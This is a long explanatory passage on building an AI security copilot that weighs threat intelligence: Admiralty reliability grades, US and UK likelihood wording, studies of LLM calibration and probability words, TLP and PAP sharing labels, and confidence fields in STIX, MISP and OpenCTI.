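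The best argument for keeping two marks is in Samet's own table, where B4 and D3 both average 0.48 but call for different work. A B4 means a usually reliable source has reported something that conflicts with what the officer knows, so someone should check for a typing error or a hijacked account. A D3 means a poor source has said something unremarkable, so the next step is to look for better evidence. A single number would hide this difference and be hard to correct later. If a company learns that attackers took over a feed in March, it needs to find and regrade every claim that relied on that feed, and it can't remove the feed's contribution from a 0.48 unless someone recorded it separately.

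A single number also makes it easy for the next reader to count the source's reputation twice. There is little reason for software to use only one of the two systems, because a program can store the letter, the digit and the reasons for each, and calculate a probability only when it has to make a decision. Samet wanted numbers partly so that computer models could use them directly, and the program would still supply them.

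### The standard for a model

Neither experiment tested whether analysts who follow the grades end up believing true things, because Samet's camps were imaginary and Kelly and colleagues showed their participants no reports. The experiments measured how far people agree with each other and with themselves. A copilot could match the participants on every measure and still block the wrong address, so using the grades as well as a trained analyst does is not a sufficient standard for it.

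A model should almost always follow the scale when it gives a clear order. The captains' average ratings fall at every step down and across the table, so a model that ranked a D4 above a B2 would fail at the easiest part of the job. There is no agreed answer to test against when the letter and digit conflict. A designer can still choose a policy, for example that the digit decides whether to block and the letter decides what to check, and then measure whether the model follows it when the same case is reworded.

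The range of human answers is too wide to test a model's probabilities against, because almost any answer between 0.40 and 0.80 would pass for a source graded C. Samet's test is better because it compares the stated probabilities with how often the claims prove true. A model should also treat the reliability of a source graded F as unknown, which the captains did not do.

There is also a reason to be stricter with a model than with an officer. Different officers make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. A copilot that works through thousands of alerts a day may misread the same grade the same way every time, and an attacker who discovers this can write documents to exploit it. Comparing the two fairly is also difficult, because the published human results cover only the people who remained after screening. Samet discarded a quarter of the officers who came to both sessions,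 and Kelly and colleagues turned away anyone who twice failed a simple question about the labels. A copilot's incoherent answers go into the investigation without any such screening.

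## Likelihood and confidence wording in intelligence judgements

An Admiralty grade applies to one report. When analysts combine several reports into a judgement, such as which group carried out an attack, the judgement needs two separate ratings. Likelihood is the stated probability that the judgement is true. Analytic confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support it. A copilot will read both in threat reports and may write both in its verdicts. They are easy to confuse because "confident" can mean either in everyday English.

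Suppose a company finds that one vendor has named the right group behind an attack in 7 of 10 cases, and a second vendor in 700 of 1,000. With no other evidence, the company gives each vendor's next attribution a 70% probability of being correct. If each vendor then makes three mistakes in a row, the first vendor's record drops to 7 out of 13, or 54%, while the second's drops only to 69.8%. The two likelihoods were the same at the start, but the first was based on far fewer cases.

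### The American and British terms

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the American rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive analysts call ICD 203. An analyst who expresses likelihood in words must use one of seven bands, each with two equivalent terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

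| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band (mostly approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
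| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands meet at their edges, so an analyst could call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and one gap includes 50%, so the British scale has no term for an even chance. The scales differ most just below 50%. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a reader who saw only the words would probably not realise that they describe the same probability.

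Analysts express confidence in different terms from likelihood. ODNI gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define the levels. It says confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. UK government analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

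American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI is less strict about mixing the two sets of likelihood terms, which it strongly discourages but allows with a disclaimer. The rule on confidence levels prevents misreadings of sentences such as "We have low confidence that the group will probably attack again". Some readers will take "low confidence" as a correction to "probably" and settle on a figure well below 55%, while others will take it as a remark about the sources. Analysts can avoid this by giving the probability in one sentence and explaining in the next how much evidence supports it.

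Intelligence analysts may follow ICD 203 only loosely. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, although analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely". Commercial security vendors have no duty to follow the directive, so when a copilot processes a vendor's report containing the word "likely", the vendor may not have meant 55–80%.

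### From source grades to an attribution

Here is an invented judgement about the address in the payroll case:

> The criminal group Tin Lantern probably operates the server at 203.0.113.40. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one vendor's report, and the vendor does not explain how it connected the server to the group.

Suppose an analyst had graded the vendor's report B3. Samet's captains read B3 as a probability of 0.67 on average, which falls within the American band for "probably". Confidence would still be low, because there is only one source and nobody can tell whether it was in a position to know.

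Police then seize the server, and the hosting company independently hands over its payment records. The analyst grades both sources A1. The records show that Tin Lantern shared the server with another group and that each used it about half the time. The analyst now writes that there is a roughly even chance that Tin Lantern was using the server when the payroll machine contacted it. A second sentence states that confidence is high. The probability is lower than before, even though the sources are much better. If the records had shown Tin Lantern as the only user, the analyst could have written "almost certainly" with the same two A1 grades.

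The digit in an Admiralty grade rates likelihood, but only for one report's claim. The 1 here means that the server did have two users, and the analyst still has to work out which of them was responsible. When a judgement just repeats a report's claim, such as "this address is malicious", the digit bears directly on the likelihood of that judgement. Source grades also cover only one of the three British criteria, the information base. An analyst with excellent sources can still reason badly, for instance by assuming that only one group uses a certain piece of malware.

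Likelihood and confidence are not completely independent. A judgement of "almost certainly" made with low confidence is hard to defend, because an analyst with thin evidence rarely has grounds for ruling out every alternative.

Likelihood and confidence also have different uses in a decision. If the copilot had to decide immediately whether to block the address, it would need only the likelihood and the harm each possible mistake would do. Confidence matters when there is time to check. If the 70% estimate rests on weak evidence, one call to the hosting provider might change it to 20% or 95%, so the call is probably worth an hour's delay. If the evidence is strong, another search will probably not change the estimate, and the company may as well decide now.

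### What models take the words to mean

A copilot has to interpret expressions of likelihood such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

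The models' average answers put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people place them. Most of their other numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People also disagree with each other about that word, and some take it to mean close to zero while others take it to mean close to fifty. A writer can use it to avoid committing to anything, and neither government's scale includes it on its own.

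The researchers then tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fits, and later asked what number that word represents. Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer words than numbers. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, which did worse than the average error of 25 it would get by answering 50 every time. This matters for anyone who runs a small, cheap model over thousands of alerts and passes its wording on to a larger one.

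Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the upward bias, and it sometimes made answers worse. When asked to explain its number for "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and answered 90%.

Earlier results were less encouraging. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some probability words but not others, and that the match changed with gendered roles and Chinese contexts. When a journal published the work, one of the researchers told readers of Fortune (2026) that a chatbot that says "likely" is not assessing the odds as a person would. Newer models appear to do better, but the two teams used different tests, so the improvement may not all be due to the models.

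The newer test also showed each word without any surrounding claim, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they would be in practice. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the attached statement to be true. People did this too, but much less. A copilot that already treats an address as suspicious might therefore assign an agency's "unlikely" a higher probability than the agency intended.

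None of the prompts gave the models an agency's own probability bands, so the study measured how models interpret the words in ordinary English. When a report follows a published scale, a designer doesn't have to rely on the model's interpretation. If the program knows who issued the report, a few lines of code can attach "20–45%" to an American "unlikely" and "25–35%" to a British one before the model reads the text.

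### What a model's own hedges are worth

A model that understands "very likely" may still use it badly when describing its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected answers in which models had hedged, checked which were correct, and calculated the probability that best predicted correctness for each hedge. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the probability for "very likely" was 0.355, while people take the phrase to mean about 0.85. For "almost certain" it was 0.677, compared with 0.92 for people.

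The individual values should be read with some caution. "Likely" came out at exactly 0.000, which suggests that the model had used the word only a few times and been wrong each time. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the researchers found a similar problem without relying on any single word. When they interpreted GPT-4o's hedges as a human would mean them, on a set of school mathematics problems, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance, scoring 0.41 where guessing gives 0.5. Using numbers fitted to the model instead raised the score to about 0.6, which is still poor.

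Better prompts help models put their uncertainty into words more faithfully, and *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements of up to 61%. Faithful wording matches only the model's own internal uncertainty, so a model can faithfully report that it is sure of something false.

### Confidence on full-length threat reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on the sort of documents a copilot reads, using 350 threat reports about 86 hacking groups. The models had to extract the group's name, the start date of its campaign, the software vulnerabilities it exploited and its method of attack. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas earlier studies with better results had used passages of roughly 20 to 100 words.

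Without worked examples in the prompt, the models named the right group 87–89% of the time and got the campaign right (both group and start date) 72–77% of the time. They found 87–90% of the vulnerabilities, but 28–33% of those they listed were wrong. Real reports often mention other groups and older attacks, and the models confused these with the main subject. Extra training on similar reports lowered GPT-4o's campaign score from 0.72 to 0.58 but raised Gemini's combined score on attack methods from 0.71 to 0.87.

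The evidence of inconsistency is weaker than the title implies. The researchers repeated each task ten times, with settings meant to minimise randomness, and calculated a range for the average score. For extraction, no range was wider than 0.03. When the models had to describe a group from memory, the widest was 0.06. These ranges show little inconsistency, though answers to individual reports may have changed while the average stayed steady.

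The team tested confidence on GPT-4o only, because the other two did not reveal the probabilities they assigned to each token. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and treated the product as the model's confidence in it. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. To measure the departure from this, they used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups of similar confidence:

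ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfect score is 0. GPT-4o's error was 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. After extra training, the error for campaigns rose to 0.48.

Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so most of the figures don't prove overconfidence by themselves. The exception comes from a test in which GPT-4o, after extra training, tried to list from memory the vulnerabilities that each group had exploited. Its accuracy rounded to zero and its calibration error was 0.91, so its average confidence must have been about 0.91 in answers that were nearly all wrong.

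All three models date from 2024, and newer tests only partly update these results. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) compares 15 models. The one labelled G5, presumably GPT-5, had the highest accuracy at linking evidence to an attacker (0.892) and at attributing campaigns (0.712). These tasks differ from Mezzi's, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) examines confidence signals in extraction from threat intelligence, including how often repeated runs give the same answer. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Ryan and others, in which open-source models scored only 0.22 out of 1 at labelling attack techniques in threat reports at realistic scale. The best current models may be better calibrated than GPT-4o was, but a designer would need to measure this before relying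 on their confidence.

### Why a model's confidence can't replace a source grade

Even if a model were perfectly calibrated on these tasks, its confidence could not replace a source grade. Mezzi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched what human curators had recorded for the report. In the payroll case, a model could extract "203.0.113.40 is malicious" from the open feed with a justified confidence of 0.99, because the feed does contain that claim. How likely the claim is to be true depends on who put it there and how they knew. A forged report in clear, simple sentences would probably produce higher confidence than an honest one full of qualifications.

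A designer could instead ask the model how likely the address is to be malicious. The model would still have only the five texts, and the text of a single accusation doesn't show its source's past record or access to the facts. Without that information, the model has to judge from style and plausibility, both of which an attacker can fake.

According to the MIT EECS article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, sending the same prompt several times measures a model's self-confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. Ten runs over the same five accusations against a server will probably agree, but they contain no more evidence about the server than one run does.

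A model's confidence is still useful for catching misreadings. If the model is unsure whether a report names Tin Lantern or another group, a person should check the passage. The program should store the model's confidence separately from the source's grade and from the analyst's confidence in the final judgement. In formats with a single confidence number, such as STIX, a standard for exchanging threat intelligence, a recipient could mistake one kind of confidence for another.

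## Traffic Light Protocol labels and why they are not reliability grades

Threat reports often have a coloured label, such as TLP:AMBER, at the top and bottom of each page. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which limits who may receive information. It doesn't indicate whether the information is true. But a copilot could easily treat it as a reason to believe or doubt a claim, because it is short, looks official and appears alongside the claim, as an Admiralty grade does.

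A British government body created the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, took the lead in standardising it in 2015. The current version is 2.0, from August 2022, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

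### Who may receive what

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the audience for each label and the circumstances in which a source may choose it.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source may use the label |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, only those present | Nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
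| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The source wants the information to stay inside that organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Recipients need support to act on it, but wider sharing carries risks |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partners in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | The information would raise awareness in the wider community |
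| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

The criteria in the last column are about the harm or benefit of sharing, not the quality of the source or how likely the claim is to be true. A source can add its own restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission.

The 2022 revision of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* renamed the least restrictive label from WHITE to CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT for sources that want to exclude recipients' clients. Version 1.0 had described AMBER as restricted to participants' organisations, but also let recipients share the information with clients who needed it. The revision also dropped FIRST's advice to usually exchange RED information verbally or in person. Anyone who followed that advice would rarely have put RED material where a copilot could retrieve it.

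Software can mishandle the AMBER+STRICT label. FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER, while the *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, a sharing group for retailers and hospitality companies, lists five. A program that searches only for the text "TLP:AMBER" will also match "TLP:AMBER+STRICT", and may then send clients information that the source wanted kept inside the recipient's company.

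### What a recipient may do with the information

TLP doesn't limit what a recipient does with information, as FIRST stated in version 1.0. A second set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), covers this. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), traces it to 2016 and to MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence. Kamienski (2022) writes in *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* that PAP sets how much risk of alerting the attacker is acceptable.

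Attackers can watch their own servers. If a company blocks an address or uploads malware to a public scanning site, the attacker may notice and move elsewhere before investigators finish. PAP uses the same colours as TLP. ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* gives yes-or-no answers for common actions, most of which a copilot's tools could carry out.

| Action | PAP:CLEAR | PAP:GREEN | PAP:AMBER | PAP:RED |
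|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search an offline copy of a public database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the organisation's live systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look the information up online | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit it to an online analysis service that may share it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Block an address at the firewall | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A copilot that automatically looks up every address it encounters will break a PAP:RED restriction before any analyst has seen the alert. The same problem arises in ordinary software. MISP's issue tracker has a request that hovering over a PAP:RED item never trigger a lookup, and that every lookup module be able to mark its source as internal or external. A copilot's designer would need to mark each of the model's tools the same way and have a program check the mark before every call.

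PAP can also forbid an action that the evidence supports. Suppose ANSSI warns the company in the payroll case that attackers control 203.0.113.40, and the warning deserves an A1 but is marked PAP:AMBER. The company has excellent grounds to block the address but isn't permitted to, even though salary records may be leaking. Someone should call ANSSI at once and ask for an exception. A copilot can only prompt that call if it reports its verdict separately from the permitted action. If its only outputs are "block" and "close the alert", it could close the alert on a confirmed attack because blocking is forbidden.

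### Any label can accompany any grade

Any of the five TLP labels can occur with any of the 36 Admiralty grades, which makes 180 possible combinations. Four examples about the payroll server's outside address cover the extremes.

| | Strong grade | Weak grade |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | **A1.** A government advisory names the address, and two unconnected teams have found the attackers' software on the machine. | **E5.** A forum user with a record of false accusations names it, and the payroll supplier's contract lists it as a backup server. |
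| TLP:RED | **A1.** Police share records from the seized server with one person at the company, because a leak would warn the suspects. | **F6.** A newcomer at a closed meeting repeats a rumour about the address and names a hosting firm that it would embarrass. |

The rumour is a good candidate for RED partly because it is unproven. FIRST lists risk to reputation among the reasons for the label, and an accusation that may be false could damage the reputation of whoever it names.

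TLP and PAP labels constrain each other. ANSSI uses only eight of the 16 possible combinations of its four TLP and four PAP levels. It never pairs TLP:CLEAR with PAP:RED, for example, presumably because there is no point in hiding an investigation from attackers who can read about it online. No similar reason rules out any pairing of a TLP label with an Admiralty grade. MISP's tag format also keeps the label and the grade separate, and IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2025) shows an AMBER label and a credibility digit as two tags.

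The label could still correlate with the truth. Public advisories have often been reviewed, and thousands of readers can report mistakes in them. Restricted reports may come from a victim with direct access to the evidence, but they may also be early warnings that nobody has had time to check. So the correlation probably varies from one source to another. A company that wants to use it should count how often each source's RED and CLEAR claims turned out to be true, and include the result in the source's grade.

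### Two opposite mistakes

A reader can trust restricted material too much or public material too little. Suppose again that the company in the payroll case blocks addresses at 0.70 and the copilot interprets Admiralty grades as Samet's captains did on average.

A partner sends a RED warning about the address, and the warning deserves a C3, or 0.60. If the copilot treats the label as a sign of inside knowledge and adds 0.10, it recommends a block, which may stop Friday's payroll run. The mistake is hard to catch because the recipient can't ask other companies whether they have seen the same thing without disclosing the warning, and can't explain the block to the payroll staff. The copilot would be giving extra trust to claims that outsiders are least able to correct. The label is also easy to forge, since anyone can type "TLP:RED" at the top of a message.

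Now suppose a public advisory names the address and deserves a B2, or 0.81. If the copilot subtracts 0.12 because "everyone has this already", the estimate falls to 0.69 and the connection stays open. Some doubt is reasonable, because attackers read public advisories too and may abandon a listed address, which the hosting provider may then rent to an innocent customer. The copilot should address that doubt by checking the advisory's date and who uses the address now, since an old RED warning can be just as out of date.

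Experiments suggest that people value information more when it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. People gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another experiment, described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, people read two real government papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They rated the papers' quality higher when the papers were presented as secret. People also thought decisions were wiser when they were based on supposedly secret information.

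The preference is sometimes rational because secret information is sometimes better, as the intelligence-studies blog Sources and Methods (2013) relays from the paper. A reader who knows nothing else about a document might reasonably take secrecy as a small point in its favour. But secrecy still made a difference with the 1995 papers, even though they carried the names of the State Department and the National Security Council. A copilot that already has a grade for the source and the claim has even less reason to use the label.

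Professionals may have the same habit. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023) describes a strong preference in US intelligence agencies for classified over open-source information, "at times to the detriment of accuracy". None of this evidence concerns TLP, which FIRST explicitly distinguishes from formal classification. Security analysts who see AMBER labels every day may not be influenced by them. Comparing secret with public material also doesn't show whether secrecy raises people's trust or publicity lowers it, because that would require a third version with no label.

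### A test for models

There seems to be no published test of whether TLP labels change how much weight a language model gives a report's claims. A model may give more weight to restricted reports if it picked up people's respect for secrets from its training text, or to TLP:CLEAR reports if it associates that label with official advisories.

A simple test would change only the label. The tester collects, say, 200 claims about addresses and files whose truth investigators have since settled, and gives each one a fixed Admiralty grade. The tester then makes six copies of each claim, one for each label and one without any, and shows every copy to the model in a fresh session. The model estimates the probability that the claim is true and decides whether to block. For each label L, the average effect is:

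shift(L) = average of [ p(claim with L) − p(same claim with no label) ]

If a model doesn't treat a sharing label as evidence of whether a report is true, the average shift should be close to zero for every label. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the tester should also count how many blocking decisions change. Some will change by chance, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. The tester can estimate how many by running the unlabelled copies twice.

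A model that ignores every mark would also get a shift of zero. To rule this out, the tester should change some grades from B3 to D3 while keeping the label fixed. The model's estimate should then fall, as the captains' did. The tester should also ask the model whether it may pass the claim to a client. The answer should change from yes to no when AMBER becomes AMBER+STRICT, while the probability stays the same.

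### What the labels should control in a copilot

The proper uses of TLP in a copilot are to limit what enters the model and what a given user gets back. FIRST lets designers decide the details of automated exchange, as long as they follow the standard.

If an outside company hosts the model, putting a report into the prompt shares the report with that company. ANSSI lets a recipient share AMBER information with a contractor that protects the recipient's systems, but RED information only with a contractor embedded in the organisation. It also allows public cloud services dedicated to investigation or detection at every PAP level, if they stay isolated from the systems they monitor. ANSSI's rules don't mention language models. They probably allow a dedicated security copilot under a suitable contract, but not a general chatbot.

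The program also has to account for who issued a label. ANSSI lets recipients of its RED information share it with an internal team that needs it, whereas FIRST limits RED to the individual recipients. ANSSI applies its own definition only to information it produces, and follows FIRST's definitions for outside material that has only a TLP label.

The sharing limits have to cover summaries and conclusions in the model's output as well as quotations. If no public source mentions 203.0.113.40, a help-desk employee who reads in the copilot's answer that attackers control it has learned what was in the RED message. The model may fail to follow an instruction to keep the message confidential, so it is safer for the program to check who is asking before it searches and retrieve only documents that person is allowed to see.

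The model could have used anything in its input, whether or not it cites it. The people who may see an answer are therefore those who may see every document d in the retrieved material C:

R(answer) = ∩ R(d), for every d in C

R is the set of permitted readers, and ∩ keeps only the people who appear in every set. Storing only the strictest colour isn't enough, because if Alice receives one RED message and Bob another, neither may see an answer based on both messages.

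Admiralty grades don't combine like this. Adding the F6 rumour to the A1 police records means fewer people may read the answer, but it doesn't make the police records less likely to be true.

When the program filters documents by reader, two analysts can ask the same question and get different verdicts because only one of them is allowed to see the RED warning. The program should log which documents each verdict used and restrict access to that log too. Saved notes need the same limits as the documents they are based on. Otherwise, in a shared memory, a note based on Alice's RED message could appear in Bob's next case without its label.

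## Reliability and confidence fields in STIX, MISP and OpenCTI

A copilot usually gets its threat intelligence from a database, so a grade helps only if the database stores it. The STIX format and the open-source platforms MISP and OpenCTI can all record how much to believe a claim, but they do so differently, and a grade can change or disappear when a report moves between them.

Suppose a security vendor reports that attackers control 203.0.113.40, the address in the payroll case, and an analyst at the company grades the report B2.

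### STIX has a number for the claim but no field for the source

STIX breaks intelligence into objects, which are short records with named properties. The vendor's accusation would be an indicator object. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a corrected draft from OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, allows an indicator to have a confidence property. This is a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure the object's creator is that its data is correct. An appendix converts the digits of the Admiralty scale into this number. MISP has its own, slightly different numbers, which also cover the scale's letters.

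| Digit | STIX confidence (range) | MISP value | Letter | MISP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 (80–100) | 100 | A | 100 |
| 2 | 70 (60–79) | 75 | B | 75 |
| 3 | 50 (40–59) | 50 | C | 50 |
| 4 | 30 (20–39) | 25 | D | 25 |
| 5 | 10 (0–19) | 0 | E | 0 |
| 6 | Property left out | 50 | F | 50 |

The 2 in the analyst's grade becomes 70 in STIX, and software that displays Admiralty digits must turn any number from 60 to 79 back into a 2. A 6 gets no number, and a recipient must treat the missing confidence as unspecified, which is the right way to handle a claim that nobody could judge.

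None of the properties that STIX objects share has a place for a source grade such as the vendor's B. An indicator can name its creator, so the company could look up its own grade for the vendor. But the name is optional, and some creators leave it out to stay anonymous. Also, if a partner adds a sentence to the vendor's indicator before passing it on, the partner has to publish a new object and becomes its creator. OASIS recommends linking the new object to the original but doesn't require it. Without the link, the company would look up its grade for the partner instead of the vendor.

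STIX also has a separate object type for the address alone, with neither a creator nor a confidence value. A copilot that retrieves only that object receives 203.0.113.40 without the claim that it is malicious or the source of that claim.

There were reasons to leave the Admiralty reliability letter out of STIX. When the STIX committee discussed the scale by email, Dean (2016) pointed out in *MISP Taxonomies* that one organisation may think highly of a source that another distrusts, and that re-shared data may lack the information needed for a grade. A letter inside the vendor's own object would be the vendor's grade for itself. This seems a better argument for recording who assigned each letter than for omitting it. Another participant, Dave Cridland, objected that the Admiralty code couldn't be mapped to a single confidence score. Keirstead (2016) agreed that STIX would need measures besides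 confidence but wanted to tackle them one at a time, and STIX still has no standard property for the letter.

Strictly, the company can't put its own 2 in the vendor's indicator either, because only an object's creator may issue a new version. It can instead attach an opinion object, which has five possible values from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and a field for an explanation. *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021), from CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, translates "probably true" as "agree", so the company's B2 would reach other STIX users as "agree". An analyst could type the B into the explanation, but other software wouldn't look for it there.

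### Several kinds of confidence share one number

OASIS's appendix also has conversions for Low, Medium and High, for a ten-point scale, and for likelihood terms such as "probable". The converted values all go in the same property, so a recipient can't tell which scale the sender used.

The earlier judgement that the group Tin Lantern "probably" operates the server was made with low confidence because it rests on one unexplained report. A sender who encodes "probably" writes 70, and a sender who encodes "low" writes 15. Software that shows Admiralty digits will display the 70 as "Probably true" and the 15 as "Improbable". A reader would take "Improbable" to mean that the group probably isn't responsible, when the sender meant only that the evidence was thin.

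The error can also make a claim look better corroborated than it is. A vendor that rates its own claim "High" writes 85, which falls in the range for the digit 1, "Confirmed by other sources", even if nobody else has looked at the claim. A committee member raised this problem in OASIS's *MISP Taxonomies* thread in 2016, before the confidence property became part of the standard.

Even the term used for a likelihood can change in STIX. The American intelligence directive reserves "almost certain" for 95–99%, but OASIS's version of that scale starts the term at 90%. An analyst's 92% is therefore "very likely" under the directive but "almost certain" in STIX.

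CISA's scoring method shows how a program might choose the number in the first place. It puts each accused address through these checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the address is on a list of known harmless ones, the accusation is improbable (10).
2. If the organisation has observed the indicator itself, the accusation is confirmed (90).
3. If an analyst has verified it before, it is probably true (70).
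4. If another source confirms it, it is possibly true (50). Otherwise it is doubtfully true (30).

The method deliberately ignores the submitter's reputation, in keeping with the rule that the letter for a source's reliability should not influence the digit for the information's credibility. It also sensibly limits the effect of repetition. If the company had only the accusations from outside, the score would not rise above 50, however many copies there were.

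A new accusation against an address gets a worse result. If CISA has no other information about the address, the method gives the claim a confidence value of 30 and the opinion "disagree", even though CISA has found nothing against it. This is because CISA adopted the US Army's definition of a 4. Under NATO's definitions, the claim would get a 6, which has no confidence value in STIX.

The second check also needs care. The payroll company has "observed" 203.0.113.40 in the sense that its server connected to that address. CISA's examples include detection by a security sensor, which is better evidence than a connection. But a programmer who took "observed" literally would mark every suspect address in the firewall log as confirmed.

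### MISP keeps both marks, then averages them

MISP stores the analyst's grade as two tags:

admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"

admiralty-scale:information-credibility="2"

The tags preserve both marks, and a program can search for either. Each tag also has a numeric value, which IETF's description of the tag format recommends using for scoring and filtering. The description gives F and 6 a value of 50, the same as C and 3, so a source with no record scores the same as one that has provided valid information in the past. A value of zero would be worse, because it would treat unknown sources as bad ones.

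The file also has a seventh letter, G, which is not in the Admiralty scale. It marks a "deliberately deceptive" source and has a value of 0, the same as E. In the notes accompanying the tags, *Admiralty Scale*, the maintainers write that an added code, presumably G, has made the values inconsistent and that they still need to check other documents. E and G call for different responses, because an unreliable source may be careless, while a deceptive one may have chosen its claim to make the company do something harmful.

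MISP can combine tag values into a score that falls as an indicator ages. Its standard formula is:

score = base × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since someone last reported seeing the indicator, τ is its lifetime, and δ sets how the score falls over that lifetime. The base is a weighted average of the tag values, and whoever runs the system chooses the weights. The decay makes sense for addresses, which often change owners.

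Suppose the company weights the letter and digit equally, sets the lifetime to 120 days and sets δ to 2. After 30 days, the B2 falls from 75 to 37.5 and an F6 falls from 50 to 25. If the company ignores anything below 30, it will use the B2 for about 43 days and the F6 for about 19.

The averaging loses more information than the decay does. With equal weights, eight of the 36 grades start at 50: A5, B4, C3, C6, D2, E1, F3 and F6. They include the national agency's accusation, which the supplier's contract contradicts (A5), and the forum user's accusation, which investigators confirmed (E1). By the averages from Samet's captains, a company that blocks at 0.70 should act on the E1 but not on the A5. Giving the digit more weight would separate these two, but C3, C6, F3 and F6 would still tie with any weights.

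A decayed score also mixes age with quality. A month-old B2 scores 37.5, but so does a new C4, which is a doubtful claim from a middling source. An analyst would want to check who uses the address now for the B2, and whether the accusation was ever true for the C4. A copilot that receives only the score can't determine which check to propose.

### OpenCTI attaches the letter to the author

Of the three, only OpenCTI's documentation gives a worked example of a B2 grade. In its *Reliability and Confidence*, an organisation rates a provider's reliability B, and an analyst gives the provider's report a confidence level of "2 - Probably True". The platform displays the two together. Users can also give a report its own reliability letter when the provider is only passing on someone else's work, which keeps the original author's reliability separate from the provider's.

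OpenCTI merged the digit, which grades information credibility, with confidence because most teams use a single confidence level. OpenCTI stores this as a number from 0 to 100, and administrators can change the labels along the scale for each type of entry, so two organisations could label the same score of 70 differently.

These fields also control what the platform does. An earlier edition of OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* lists effects on merging duplicates and filtering the data streams between platforms. A company can, for example, choose to use only information from authors graded A or B.

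*Breaking change*, a post by Filigran, the company that makes OpenCTI, explains how the platform merges objects. When two sources submit the same object, the newer version replaces the existing one only if its confidence is at least as high. A feed that marked everything 100 could therefore overwrite a company's own work. To prevent this, Filigran introduced a maximum confidence level for each user, including the accounts that import feeds. Under the current documentation, users can't change or delete entries with confidence above their own maximum, and where two confidence levels are possible, the platform uses the lower one.

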